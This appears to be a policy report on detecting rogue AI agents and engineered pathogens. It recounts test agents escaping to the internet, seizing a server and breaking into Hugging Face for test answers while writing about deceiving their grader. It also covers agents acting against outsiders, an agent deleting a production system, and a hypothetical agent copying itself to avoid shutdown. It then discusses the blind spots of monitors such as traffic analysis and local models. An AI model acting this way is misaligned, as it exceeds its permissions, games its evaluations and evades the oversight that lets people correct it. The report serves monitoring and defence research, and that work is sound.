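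Two automatic alerts followed. On 27 June a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to the test and the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the server failed under the agents' traffic, and the next day investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents regained internet access a day later.

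On Saturday 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to the test. In less than 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face noticed first. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", that is, between two and five days after it began. Its detection software uses a language model to pick out real signals from the many security alerts it receives each day.

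Hugging Face could tell that an automated system was responsible, but neither it nor OpenAI knew whose model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned what agents were doing inside its own network, not the break-in. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. By then nine days had passed since the break-in began, and 55 days since agents first reached the internet through the server.

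Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. OpenAI says only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Its tools and staff had detected something wrong in May, June and early July, but the tests still went ahead. More monitoring would have made little difference unless somebody had the duty and the authority to stop the run.

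OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The software reads a model's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about trying to deceive the software that graded them, but OpenAI made it after the break-in, when it knew what to look for. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a 91-page independent analysis on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review leaves out the warnings of May and June.

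Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In ten of 122 runs of cybersecurity tests on several models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse filters switched off, for the other two. Scientific American reported that some agents sent people malicious files or planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools. One agent tried to get its code into shared software, but the maintainer rejected it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped.

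AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. That hour excludes the time staff took to discover the activity, which lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the institute's technical paper, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. As far as the institute knows, the attempts all failed and harmed nobody.

The Australian government waited much longer, between two and four months, for OpenAI to tell it about the agent in its health statistics portal.

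| Event | Who noticed or reported it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet through an OpenAI server, 26 May | An OpenAI team | Noticed at around the same time |
| Agents take over the server, 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tools | One day to the first alert, nine to taking the server offline |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face | Two to five days |
| Investigators trace that break-in to OpenAI | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | Nine days |
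| AISI's test agents act against outsiders, 25–28 July | AISI | About an hour from discovery to containment |
| Agent enters the Australian portal, June | OpenAI told the authorities | Two to four months |

Hardware monitoring is meant to detect someone training a powerful model in secret, or a model copying itself to machines that its developer cannot reach. A government register of chips would not have shortened any of the delays at OpenAI, because the agents were running on hardware that the company was entitled to use, for a test that it had approved.

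### Chips and data centres

Hardware appeals to regulators because chips are physical objects that officials can count, unlike datasets and trained models, which anyone can copy. A few companies also dominate key steps in making chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through computing power on these facts. It adds that training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips, which sit in large data centres and use a great deal of electricity.

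A proposed international *chip registry* could record each AI chip's serial number, its owner and every later sale. Officials could add up the entries to learn how much computing power each company or country holds. Inspectors could compare the list with the racks in a data centre, and missing chips would suggest smuggling or a hidden site. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects new chips to be much easier to track than those already sold, because a few factories make virtually all the advanced ones. Smuggled chips may have left no paperwork. Governments might also hide chips by stockpiling them before a ban or by refusing to let rivals into military data centres.

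A registry shows where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key so that no other machine can answer in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after five milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A congested network makes the chip look farther away than it is, so a slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved it. The check can confirm that a chip is in roughly the right region, but it can't show what the chip is computing.

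Unregistered data centres may be detectable by their size. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites a specialist in satellite images who said that analysts can track the construction of very large data centres through commercial images and announcements of chip purchases. Analysts could also use electricity records to estimate how many chips a site's power supply could support, then compare that number with what the owner had declared.

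Power use is a promising way to detect the training of leading AI models, but little else. If an AI chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the 10,000 or 100,000 chips that Barnett says are needed to train a leading model would draw 14 or 140 megawatts. The lower figure is roughly the average consumption of 45,000 British homes. Once a model has been trained, though, it can run on a cluster too small for a satellite to detect. One of Bollinger's interviewees, a cybersecurity director, put the minimum for a leading system at 8 to 16 chips, or 72 and more for some designs. Sixteen chips would draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as three home car chargers, and 72 would draw about 100, as much as one fast charger at a motorway service station.

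Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. He concludes that governments should concentrate on preventing dangerous training. Under the scheme he describes, they would ban training runs above a certain size, gather all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model anyway, officials would have to watch even the small clusters able to run it, which he suspects would be too difficult. They also could not rely on a promise to delete the model, because even the largest open models take up only around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would cross a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours.

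Better methods also weaken any limit on the size of training runs. According to Barnett, estimates of how much they reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. At the slow end of the range, it would take about 120 chips after four years. At the fast end, it would take about three chips after two years, and monitoring large data centres would be pointless. The range is too wide to predict how long a registry would stay useful.

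Developers might also learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or reduce their permitted size. They could also ask internet providers to look for the data transfer patterns of such a run, though he accepts that a competent adversary might defeat this. These measures would affect far more people than a rule about giant data centres, which applies to a few dozen companies. Limits on small clusters would affect universities and ordinary businesses, and the search for suspicious transfers would extend to everyone's traffic.

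Sastry and colleagues want to exclude small-scale computing from such controls, partly to protect privacy. That limit is sensible for a scheme aimed at training, but a rogue copy of an existing model would run on the kind of small cluster they would exempt. Governments therefore probably can't use hardware monitoring to search for escaped copies without extending it to small clusters.

### Checks at cloud providers

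A rogue system, or a person who wants to run one, may find it easier to rent chips than to buy them. Under know-your-customer checks, cloud providers would start by collecting identity documents, company ownership and payment details, and asking how much computing the customer wants and for what. They would use this information to judge whether the customer exists and whether the order suits its business. For example, they would question an order for 10,000 chips from a new company with no staff and no products.

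Sastry and colleagues also discuss requiring cloud providers and AI developers to report how much computing power they use for training. A regulator would learn from these reports who was building a large model, without seeing the model or its data. They also suggest monitoring workloads, which means recording enough about a chip's activity to infer what kind of job it is doing. Barnett writes that this would ideally distinguish training from *inference*, the running of a finished model, without exposing anything else. Engineers have proposed chips that would report only the answer to a specific question, such as whether a job is training or inference. If states did not trust those reports, Barnett expects they would demand to see everything that every chip was running.

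In the Hugging Face attack, even a perfect know-your-customer check would have identified only the real customers, who had been careless, and not the agents using their accounts. The agents got into those accounts with credentials that people had left exposed online, rather than opening cloud accounts under false names. One agent also took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public, and used it as a base for reaching Hugging Face.

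Billing records might reveal an agent that pays for its own computing, but the amount it spent would not stand out. A very active agent could produce five million *tokens* a day, the word fragments by which AI companies measure and charge for text. Bollinger and colleagues put the cost at around $75 a day, or about $27,000 a year, and plenty of small software companies spend as much. Cloud providers would do better to look for a change in a known customer's habits, such as sudden heavy use from an account that had been quiet for a year, much as banks do to detect stolen cards. This would show only that something was odd, and staff would have to phone the customer to find out what.

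### Traces on the network

*Signals in the Noise* is the most systematic attempt so far to list the signs of a rogue AI system that an outsider might see. Its five authors, working through a programme run by Arcadia Impact, published it on 23 June 2026, less than three weeks before the Hugging Face attack. They asked how much *open-source intelligence* (intelligence drawn from publicly available information) could contribute without secret powers or the cooperation of AI companies. Over twelve weeks, they reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in AI, cybersecurity and open-source investigation. They present the results as a starting point that nobody has yet tested against real incidents.

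One of the two threat models Bollinger and colleagues use is the "power-seeking agent", an AI system that escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money or other resources. In their hypothetical example, an agent predicts that an evaluation will lead to it being altered or shut down, so it copies itself to outside servers first. They judged that current systems could not yet do all of this but were getting closer.

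In "institutional compromise", an AI agent uses the wide powers an organisation has given it in ways its superiors never intended, without escaping. A hypothetical example is a defence ministry whose logistics system reroutes military supplies to improve efficiency, gives plausible reasons when anyone asks, and leaves front-line troops short when a war starts. Existing systems could cause this kind of failure. In December 2025 an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted the working system and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage. Searching for intruders would not have helped, because the agent had permission to be there.

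They identify 12 traces that the two kinds of system might leave, and rate each for how feasible it is to observe and how informative it would be.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users publish, showing an AI system disobeying or manipulating them | High | High |
| Work that goes far beyond the task, or skill out of proportion to the goal | High | High |
| Traffic to the providers of leading AI models | Medium | High |
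| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low, or high with a regulator's access | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and official filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code, leaked keys and unapproved use of AI tools | High | Medium |
| Reports in public databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
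| The security record of companies that sell AI agents | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a pace or for a length of time that no human could manage | Medium | Low |

Traffic to model providers is rated a high-value signal because the hardware is expensive. Few people own the chips to run a leading model, so with most agents, a program on an ordinary computer opens files and clicks buttons while the model that decides what to do next runs in a provider's data centre. The program has to contact the provider at every step of reasoning, and each time the computer looks up the provider's address and opens an encrypted connection. Someone watching the network can't read the content but can see which provider the computer contacted, when, and how much data it sent. An agent can change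 its style or its schedule, but it can't easily do without its model. The cybersecurity director among the interviewees called this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

That is one practitioner's opinion, and the infrastructure part of the study drew on only four of the interviews. The traffic is also hard to interpret, because millions of people and programs now contact the same few providers all day, and a connection shows only that somebody is using AI. Bollinger and colleagues accept that unusual patterns would stand out only at an exceptional scale or time of day.

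They are less clear about who could monitor this traffic. In their summary they write that observers need no privileged access or regulatory powers, but later they list the same traffic among signals that outsiders cannot see without access to the machine itself. The second statement is closer to the truth. An office network's operator, an internet company or the model's provider can see these connections, but a researcher relying on public information cannot.

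Who does the monitoring matters a good deal for civil liberties. A model provider that studies its own customers' usage is monitoring at level 1, and an employer can reasonably check what leaves its own network. If a government required internet companies to record every connection to an AI provider, that would be bulk collection, at level 3. The government would have a record of who in the country uses AI, how often and at what hours, but could not read their questions. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that tapping providers' traffic would need different legal powers and oversight from the method they propose.

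The Hugging Face attack is a useful test of their list because they drew it up beforehand. Two of the traces they valued most were present. The agents used remarkable skill for a trivial purpose, breaking into a company to get answers to a test, and they made connections that nobody expected. The agents also left files in public datasets, where an outsider might in principle have found them. But the trace that the cybersecurity director thought most reliable would have been missing, because the models were running inside OpenAI and the agents didn't need to contact an outside provider to run them.

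### Why local models leave less to see

When an agent runs entirely on its owner's hardware, there is no provider to contact, and no other company has a bill, a customer record or a log of what the agent does. Its visits to websites look like anyone else's. The machine itself may hold detailed records, but only someone with access to it can read them. Bollinger and colleagues rate the traces visible from outside as close to zero.

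Several interviewees were not very worried. One, a software engineer, said that models running on computers worth less than $5,000 were "really not that smart", and expected rising memory prices to push capable systems further towards the large providers. If that is right, large providers will remain a chokepoint for some time.

Events since June count against this view. After the July attack, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Hugging Face has much better hardware than a household, but any well-equipped organisation could now run a model capable of serious security work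 without sending data to a provider, and an intruder on that organisation's machines might do the same. Anthropic's October experiments with household devices suggest that the hardware requirements may fall further.

Safety training offers little reassurance when people can modify the model. Bollinger and colleagues cite a study of more than 8,600 modified models on Hugging Face, which users had downloaded a total of 43 million times. The original models complied with about 19 per cent of unsafe requests, and the modified versions complied with 80 per cent. The study is about people misusing AI, not AI escaping control, but it shows how many copies are circulating without any developer able to supervise them.

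For local systems, the best evidence may come from people who encounter a strange agent, such as website owners and software maintainers. They may be the only witnesses, and can report it to one of several public databases of AI incidents. But nobody has to investigate these reports, and people may not notice anything unusual if the agent behaves like an ordinary user.

One interviewee thought it futile to try to tell agents from people, and recommended treating a suspicious agent like any other intruder. This approach suits the owner of a hacked server, who wants the attacker out, whatever it is. Hugging Face removed its attacker before it knew which model was involved. But a government needs to know whether it faces a criminal gang, a foreign state or a system that nobody is directing. Security teams do not usually record whether an attack involved AI, according to another interviewee,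 so researchers have few past cases to help them learn to tell the difference.

A security engineer said of years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically, "We never really succeeded at that." He had found hand-written descriptions of known attacks more effective. Hugging Face's experience is more encouraging, since a language model helped its staff separate unusual activity from noise. But that is a single success, and the company knew what normally happens on its own machines, while a national monitor would have to learn what is normal for everyone.

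### What users report, and how to grade it

The Loss of Control Observatory avoids most of these difficulties by reading only what people choose to publish. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it. Its researchers collected more than 183,000 records of conversations and work sessions with AI systems that users posted between October 2025 and March 2026. They looked for *scheming*, in which a system pursues a hidden aim while avoiding human oversight, and found 698 credible incidents. In one case, a system kept up a deception for months. In another, an agent published a hostile article about a software developer who had rejected its code.

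The 698 incidents amount to about one in every 260 records, but that rate doesn't measure how often AI systems misbehave, because people are more likely to post conversations that surprised them than ones that went as expected. There were 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first. Some of that rise may reflect worse behaviour, but more people were also giving agents real work and sharing the results. The incidents show that systems will sometimes deceive their users, but Bollinger and colleagues stress that the incidents are not evidence of AI operating independently in the world.

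The Observatory is cheap and intrudes little on privacy. It needs no warrant, and it leaves out people who post nothing. Because it relies on users' complaints, it will miss any AI system that has no users, including the self-copying program that most alarms the Observatory's supporters. It is better suited to showing whether small acts of disobedience by AI are becoming more common, which might give some warning of larger ones.

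A report is more useful if the people receiving it agree on how serious the incident is. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, has proposed warning levels for loss of control that run from 0 to 5. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, uses three bands. "Deviation" covers harm too small to affect a whole country. "Bounded" loss of control means severe damage that people can contain, but only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible.

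The Hugging Face attack looks like a deviation on Apollo's scale, because the agents were rogue for a time but OpenAI regained control. The company stopped the tests soon after it investigated the alert of 19 July, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the main model involved. A scale makes it easier to describe such an incident calmly. It would also help an official explain why a deviation calls for a report and an investigation, while a bounded loss of control might justify emergency powers.

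### What an alert would trigger

Inside an AI company, the obvious response is to stop the agents. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find something worrying, and the most serious alerts will page someone at any hour. If on-call staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to shut tests down automatically when nobody answers.

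The important change is that staff would have to stop a run unless they could show that the problem was harmless. In June, they saw evidence of a problem and let the run continue because they did not think it serious enough to stop. An hour would also have been quick enough in July, when the agents took most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems. But these are a company's own promises, and outsiders cannot easily check that staff keep them when a pause would delay a product. Frequent false alarms would also make pausing expensive.

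Outside the company where an agent started, the first task is to work out who or what is responsible. In a RAND exercise, players acted as senior American officials facing a wave of cyberattacks, without knowing whether a foreign government, some other group or an AI system acting alone was behind it. The answer affected nearly everything they might do. Threatening a foreign government makes sense if it ordered the attack, but if an AI system has escaped from a laboratory, that government's help may be what officials most need. In the Hugging Face case, two cooperative companies needed nine days to identify the source. Officials in a crisis might have only hours, and rival states would have little reason to hand over their records.

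The options are much worse for an AI system that has already spread around the world. RAND assessed three of them in 2025 and concluded that existing technical tools might not work.

One possible response to a rogue AI is to shut down the internet. Thousands of network operators in many countries would have to act together. Card payments, hospital systems and deliveries would fail, and the people fighting the AI would lose their means of communication. Copies of the AI already on computers would survive, and could start again when the connections came back.

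Another option is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere produces a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids across a huge area. The pulse might disable many of the computers running the system, though nobody could be sure it had reached every copy. It would also cut off electricity from homes, water pumps and hospitals, perhaps for months, and many people could die. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

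The third option is to build an AI system that hunts down the rogue copies, or one that spreads quickly and occupies the computing power they need. This would do less physical damage than a pulse, but the system would have to enter millions of machines without their owners' permission. To succeed, it would need to be at least as good as the rogue AI at spreading and resisting removal, and its makers might then be unable to recall it.

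## Monitoring for engineered pathogens: sewage, clinics and DNA orders

Monitors can look for an engineered pathogen before an attack, by checking DNA orders with suppliers, or afterwards, by testing patients and sewage. How urgent this is depends partly on how many would-be destroyers have the necessary skill and whether AI is giving it to the rest. Bostrom's estimate of the number of would-be destroyers left both questions open.

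### Whether AI supplies the skill

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from a randomised trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to teach themselves the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without instruction in a real laboratory, using a harmless stand-in. Seventy-seven of them could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

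Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. On that range, AI could have cut a novice's chances by about three-quarters, multiplied them by more than two and a half, or had any effect in between.

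So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and calculated afterwards that a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Some weaker evidence favoured AI. More AI users got through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the likely gain at 1.42-fold, though the interval (0.74 to 2.62) includes no gain. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

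AI helps much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. The two results are compatible because a novice can copy a correct answer, but keeping cells alive for weeks takes practice.

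Neither study covers the models available in late 2026. The laboratory participants used the Claude, Gemini and GPT models of mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer biology tools make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using AI. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the nine people who succeeded might have failed at a complete project.

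AI developers have grown more concerned. In 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards after its own trials found that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on relevant tasks 2.53-fold. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That judgement concerns groups with money and staff, not untrained individuals like those in the trial. The company was also judging its own product, using tests that outsiders can't easily repeat. The evidence justifies preparing for more capable attackers, but it doesn't show that there are many of them yet.

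### Clinics and emergency departments

Doctors often discover outbreaks by noticing something odd and sending a sample to a laboratory. Health departments have added a faster method, *syndromic surveillance*, in which they look for unusual numbers of people with similar symptoms before any diagnosis is confirmed. Hospitals send them an extract from the record of each emergency visit, often within a day. It typically gives the date, the patient's age, sex and home district, a brief description of the complaint, and any early diagnosis. Some systems add calls to health helplines, school absences or sales of cold medicine. Software compares each day's numbers with what is normal for the place and season, and staff investigate any excess.

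The records arrive quickly, but they reveal an outbreak only after enough infected people have fallen ill and felt bad enough to seek help for the numbers to stand out. Suppose a region's emergency departments see 1,000 people a day with fever or a cough. Chance alone shifts that count by about 30 in either direction, so an alarm set at three times that amount needs about 95 extra patients in one day. If one infected person in 20 goes to an emergency department, those 95 patients represent about 1,900 infections. Waiting for certainty allows many more, because an outbreak that doubles every three days grows tenfold in ten days.

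Alert doctors can still catch an outbreak early. Chinese scientists had identified the virus behind Covid-19 by about 8 January 2020. One estimate puts infections in Wuhan ten days later at 2,500 to 6,100, or 0.02 to 0.06 per cent of the city's 11 million people. But that virus gave some patients severe pneumonia. If an engineered virus spread for months before causing symptoms, doctors would see no sign of it during that time.

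Clinics also miss infections in people who stay away from them. The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance* describes a measles outbreak of 30 cases in Oregon, in a close-knit community that does not readily seek health care. Officials needed 15 weeks to stop it. Researchers later tested stored sewage and found the virus in samples taken about ten weeks before the first reported cases.

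Syndromic surveillance exposes health records. Removing names may not hide a patient's identity, since age, district and date may be enough to identify the only person in a village who went to hospital that day. But the hospital already holds these details, and a few words about a cough reveal far less than a full medical history. If a health department uses the extracts only to look for outbreaks, the intrusion is modest, and the public benefits from influenza warnings every winter.

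Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, go much further and suggest using AI to combine clinical, environmental and research data to distinguish natural outbreaks from deliberate ones. This is partly to support the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Similar software would search commercial and scientific records for unusual purchases and for collaborations with "known biological risk hubs". One system would then monitor both patients and scientists, and a researcher could attract suspicion because of a co-author. Annett and colleagues don't estimate how much earlier it would detect an attack. Sharing what agencies already know may be a less intrusive improvement. Congress's auditors have told the US health department to work with other agencies on detecting emerging diseases, according to CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS*.

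### Sewage, aircraft and swabs

The cheapest way to monitor sewage is to test it for one known germ at a time. The Independent reported in January 2026 that the American system samples more than 1,300 treatment sites that serve 147 million people. In Mesa County, Colorado, the system found measles about a week before doctors confirmed two cases, and neither patient knew of any exposure. Health officials then traced 225 of the two patients' contacts and found five more cases.

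A test of this kind can miss a close relative of the germ it was designed for. EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses* describes two unrelated measles cases in Wisconsin in February 2026. Sewage testing detected one before it was reported but missed the other, whose strain had caused 5 to 10 per cent of American cases the year before. Officials have since improved the test, but nobody can prepare one for a virus that an attacker has not yet made.

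*Metagenomic sequencing* avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one known organism. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes how an American network called CASPER does this. As of October 2025, its partners were collecting sewage from 20 cities, generally once a week. Laboratories concentrate the viruses, extract their genetic material and sequence it, producing about a billion pairs of *reads* (short strings of genetic letters) per sample. Software compares the reads with known genomes and raises an alert if it finds a pathogen of concern. It also flags reads with signs of engineering, such as a piece of a known virus joined to something that does not belong there. Staff then reconstruct the sequence around a flagged read and decide what it is.

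Nearly all the reads are irrelevant. A 2026 review, *Sequencing the wastewater virome*, cites a British study in which viruses accounted for less than 0.6 per cent of reads, even after the laboratory had filtered out solids and bacteria. Most sewage viruses infect bacteria or plants. Tracking human viruses in genetic detail requires more sensitivity than detecting their presence. The British study, *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* (Child, Airey and colleagues, 2023), concluded that untargeted sequencing was not sensitive enough for such tracking.

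### How many people would already be infected?

The answer depends mainly on three numbers. Let *n* be the number of reads a laboratory produces each week, and *K* the number of reads from the pathogen that it needs before raising the alarm. Let *a* be the share of all reads that come from the pathogen in a week when 1 per cent of the population catches it. The share rises and falls in proportion to new infections, so the reads that have accumulated by any date depend on the total number of people infected so far. This gives

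*share of people infected at detection ≈ 1% × K ÷ (n × a).*

Twice as much sequencing therefore halves the share of people infected at detection.

Measuring *a* is the hard part. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, estimated it by comparing sewage data with local infection rates. For SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, the most favourable of three American datasets gave 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or about one read in four million. If the alarm needs 100 reads, detection at 1 per cent takes 100 times four million, or roughly 400 million reads a week. Grimm and colleagues' fuller model gives 430 million. A laboratory producing a billion reads a week would then detect the virus when 0.43 per cent of people had caught it.

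The table repeats the calculation for all three datasets. The costs are Grimm and colleagues' estimates for one site for a year.

| Source of the sewage data | Reads from the virus when 1% catch it in a week | Weekly reads to detect it at 1% infected | Infected at detection, with a billion reads a week | Cost to detect at 1% | Cost to detect at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | 1 in 4 million | 430 million | 0.43% | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
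| Southern California | 1 in 17 million | 1.7 billion | 1.7% | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Ohio | 1 in 2.6 billion | 260 billion | Not detected | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

The datasets differ more than 600-fold for the same virus, even after adjusting for how many people had it. Grimm and colleagues suspect differences in sewers and laboratory methods. Until engineers know which differences matter, a city installing a system can't be sure which row of the table it will resemble. The cost also depends on the type of germ. People shed norovirus, a stomach bug, heavily in their faeces, so detecting a similar germ at 1 per cent would cost only $52,000 to $141,000 a year.

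Even in the best row, 4,300 people in a city of a million would have caught the virus before the alarm. Sequencing and analysis take about five days, and an outbreak that doubles every three days would triple in that time. Wuhan's doctors detected their outbreak at an earlier stage than that. If a disease quickly puts people in hospital, doctors would probably detect it before sewage sequencing at today's usual depth does. Sewage sequencing is more useful against a virus that spreads without obvious symptoms.

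Laboratories can improve their chances of detecting a virus by using an *enrichment panel*, a set of chemical probes that pull chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing. A panel for about 40 respiratory viruses cut the estimated cost of detecting SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01 per cent from $7.87 million to $287,000 in Southern California, and from $1.98 million to $69,100 in Northern California. The probes work for listed viruses but may make unexpected ones harder to find.

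*K* has to be calculated differently when the software is looking for signs of engineering. In simulations of altered viruses, it could flag only about 1.2 per cent of the reads, because most reads come from unaltered parts of the genome. Two flagged reads showing the same alteration are enough for an alert, so *K* is roughly 170 reads of the virus, not far from the 100 in the table. The developers estimated that a very large weekly sequencing run, at about $1.5 million a year, would typically detect an engineered virus once 0.2 per cent of people had caught it, if they shed it as they do SARS-CoV-2. On 35 billion pairs of reads from real sewage, the software produced 14 alerts. Reviewers quickly dismissed 13, and the other was a harmless laboratory tool derived from HIV.

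All these percentages refer to people whose sewage is sampled. If an outbreak starts elsewhere, many more people may have caught the virus by the time it reaches a monitored city. Monitoring airports partly addresses this, because new infections often enter a country there. O'Connor (2026), in *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports*, compared air samples with aircraft waste, travellers' nasal swabs and national clinical data. Influenza levels in the air closely tracked the clinical data (a correlation of 0.86) and the swabs (0.73), but tracked aircraft waste less closely (0.48). SARS-CoV-2 showed no significant correlation. It was in 98 per cent of the air samples, so detecting it was little use for judging whether infections were rising or falling.

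American officials and researchers want to expand this work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a federal metagenomic system. At Grimm and colleagues' prices, that would pay for detection at 0.01 per cent in about 50 places like Northern California, or a dozen like Southern California. The Department of Homeland Security's earlier network of air samplers, BioWatch, became known for disputed alarms. The department is now testing about 16 detection technologies in the New York subway and, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Augurs Major Biosurveillance Investments*, has offered prizes worth almost $1 million for software that finds threats in metagenomic data.

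The expansion may not be funded. The Trump administration has proposed cutting the existing sewage system's budget from about $125 million a year, or about 85 cents per person covered, to $25 million. *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a system like it could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic similar to Covid-19. If that is right, the system would pay for itself even if such a pandemic came once in a thousand years, provided that officials acted on the warning. The benefit is less certain for a new germ, because doctors might still give the first warning. The National Academies' *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2024) expects an outbreak elsewhere, or the first cases in a clinic, to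 prompt the search for an emerging threat in sewage.

### What sewage reveals about people

Sewage monitoring is bulk collection, but it can be one of the least intrusive kinds of monitoring. Nobody has to take a test or hand over a medical record, and the result describes a whole city. It also covers people who avoid doctors because they distrust the authorities, and they can't opt out.

Untargeted sequencing also picks up human DNA, since everyone sheds cells into the sewer. In a city of a million people, so much DNA is mixed together that it is hard to link a fragment to any one person, but this becomes easier as the group shrinks. SecureBio's New York samples come from several hospitals, and an aircraft's waste tank serves a few hundred passengers whose names the airline knows. A nasal swab usually contains a lot of DNA from the person who was swabbed. Because SecureBio publishes much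 of its data, laboratories need to remove human sequences before release. A health department could also reasonably refuse to sample a single building without a specific reason.

Sewage monitoring can also reveal research that laboratories have not announced. CASPER once flagged an engineered cytomegalovirus, which turned out to come from harmless vaccine development at one of its sites. The detection was an encouraging test of the software, but people who see such an alert could learn commercially valuable information before they know whether the virus is a threat.

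For large cities, the benefit seems well worth this intrusion. The sampling reveals little new about any individual, and it helps against ordinary diseases even if no attack occurs.

### Screening DNA orders

Monitoring sewage and clinics can detect an attack only after it has begun, but DNA synthesis companies may be able to prevent one by screening their orders. These companies make genetic material from sequences that customers send them. Screening an order takes roughly four steps.

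1. Sequence check. Software compares the order with genetic sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. Customer check. The company runs a know-your-customer check on the buyer and the buyer's institution.
3. Human review. A biologist examines any match. Dangerous germs share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so the reviewer may clear the order at once or may ask the customer what it is for.
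4. Decision. The company fills the order or refuses it, and may report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

In 2018, German police in Cologne stopped a man who was planning an attack with ricin, a plant toxin, after the CIA passed on a tip about his large online order of castor seeds. The purchase record helped expose the plot, but he had already made the toxin by the time the police stepped in. A DNA synthesis company that checks orders before shipping can intervene earlier.

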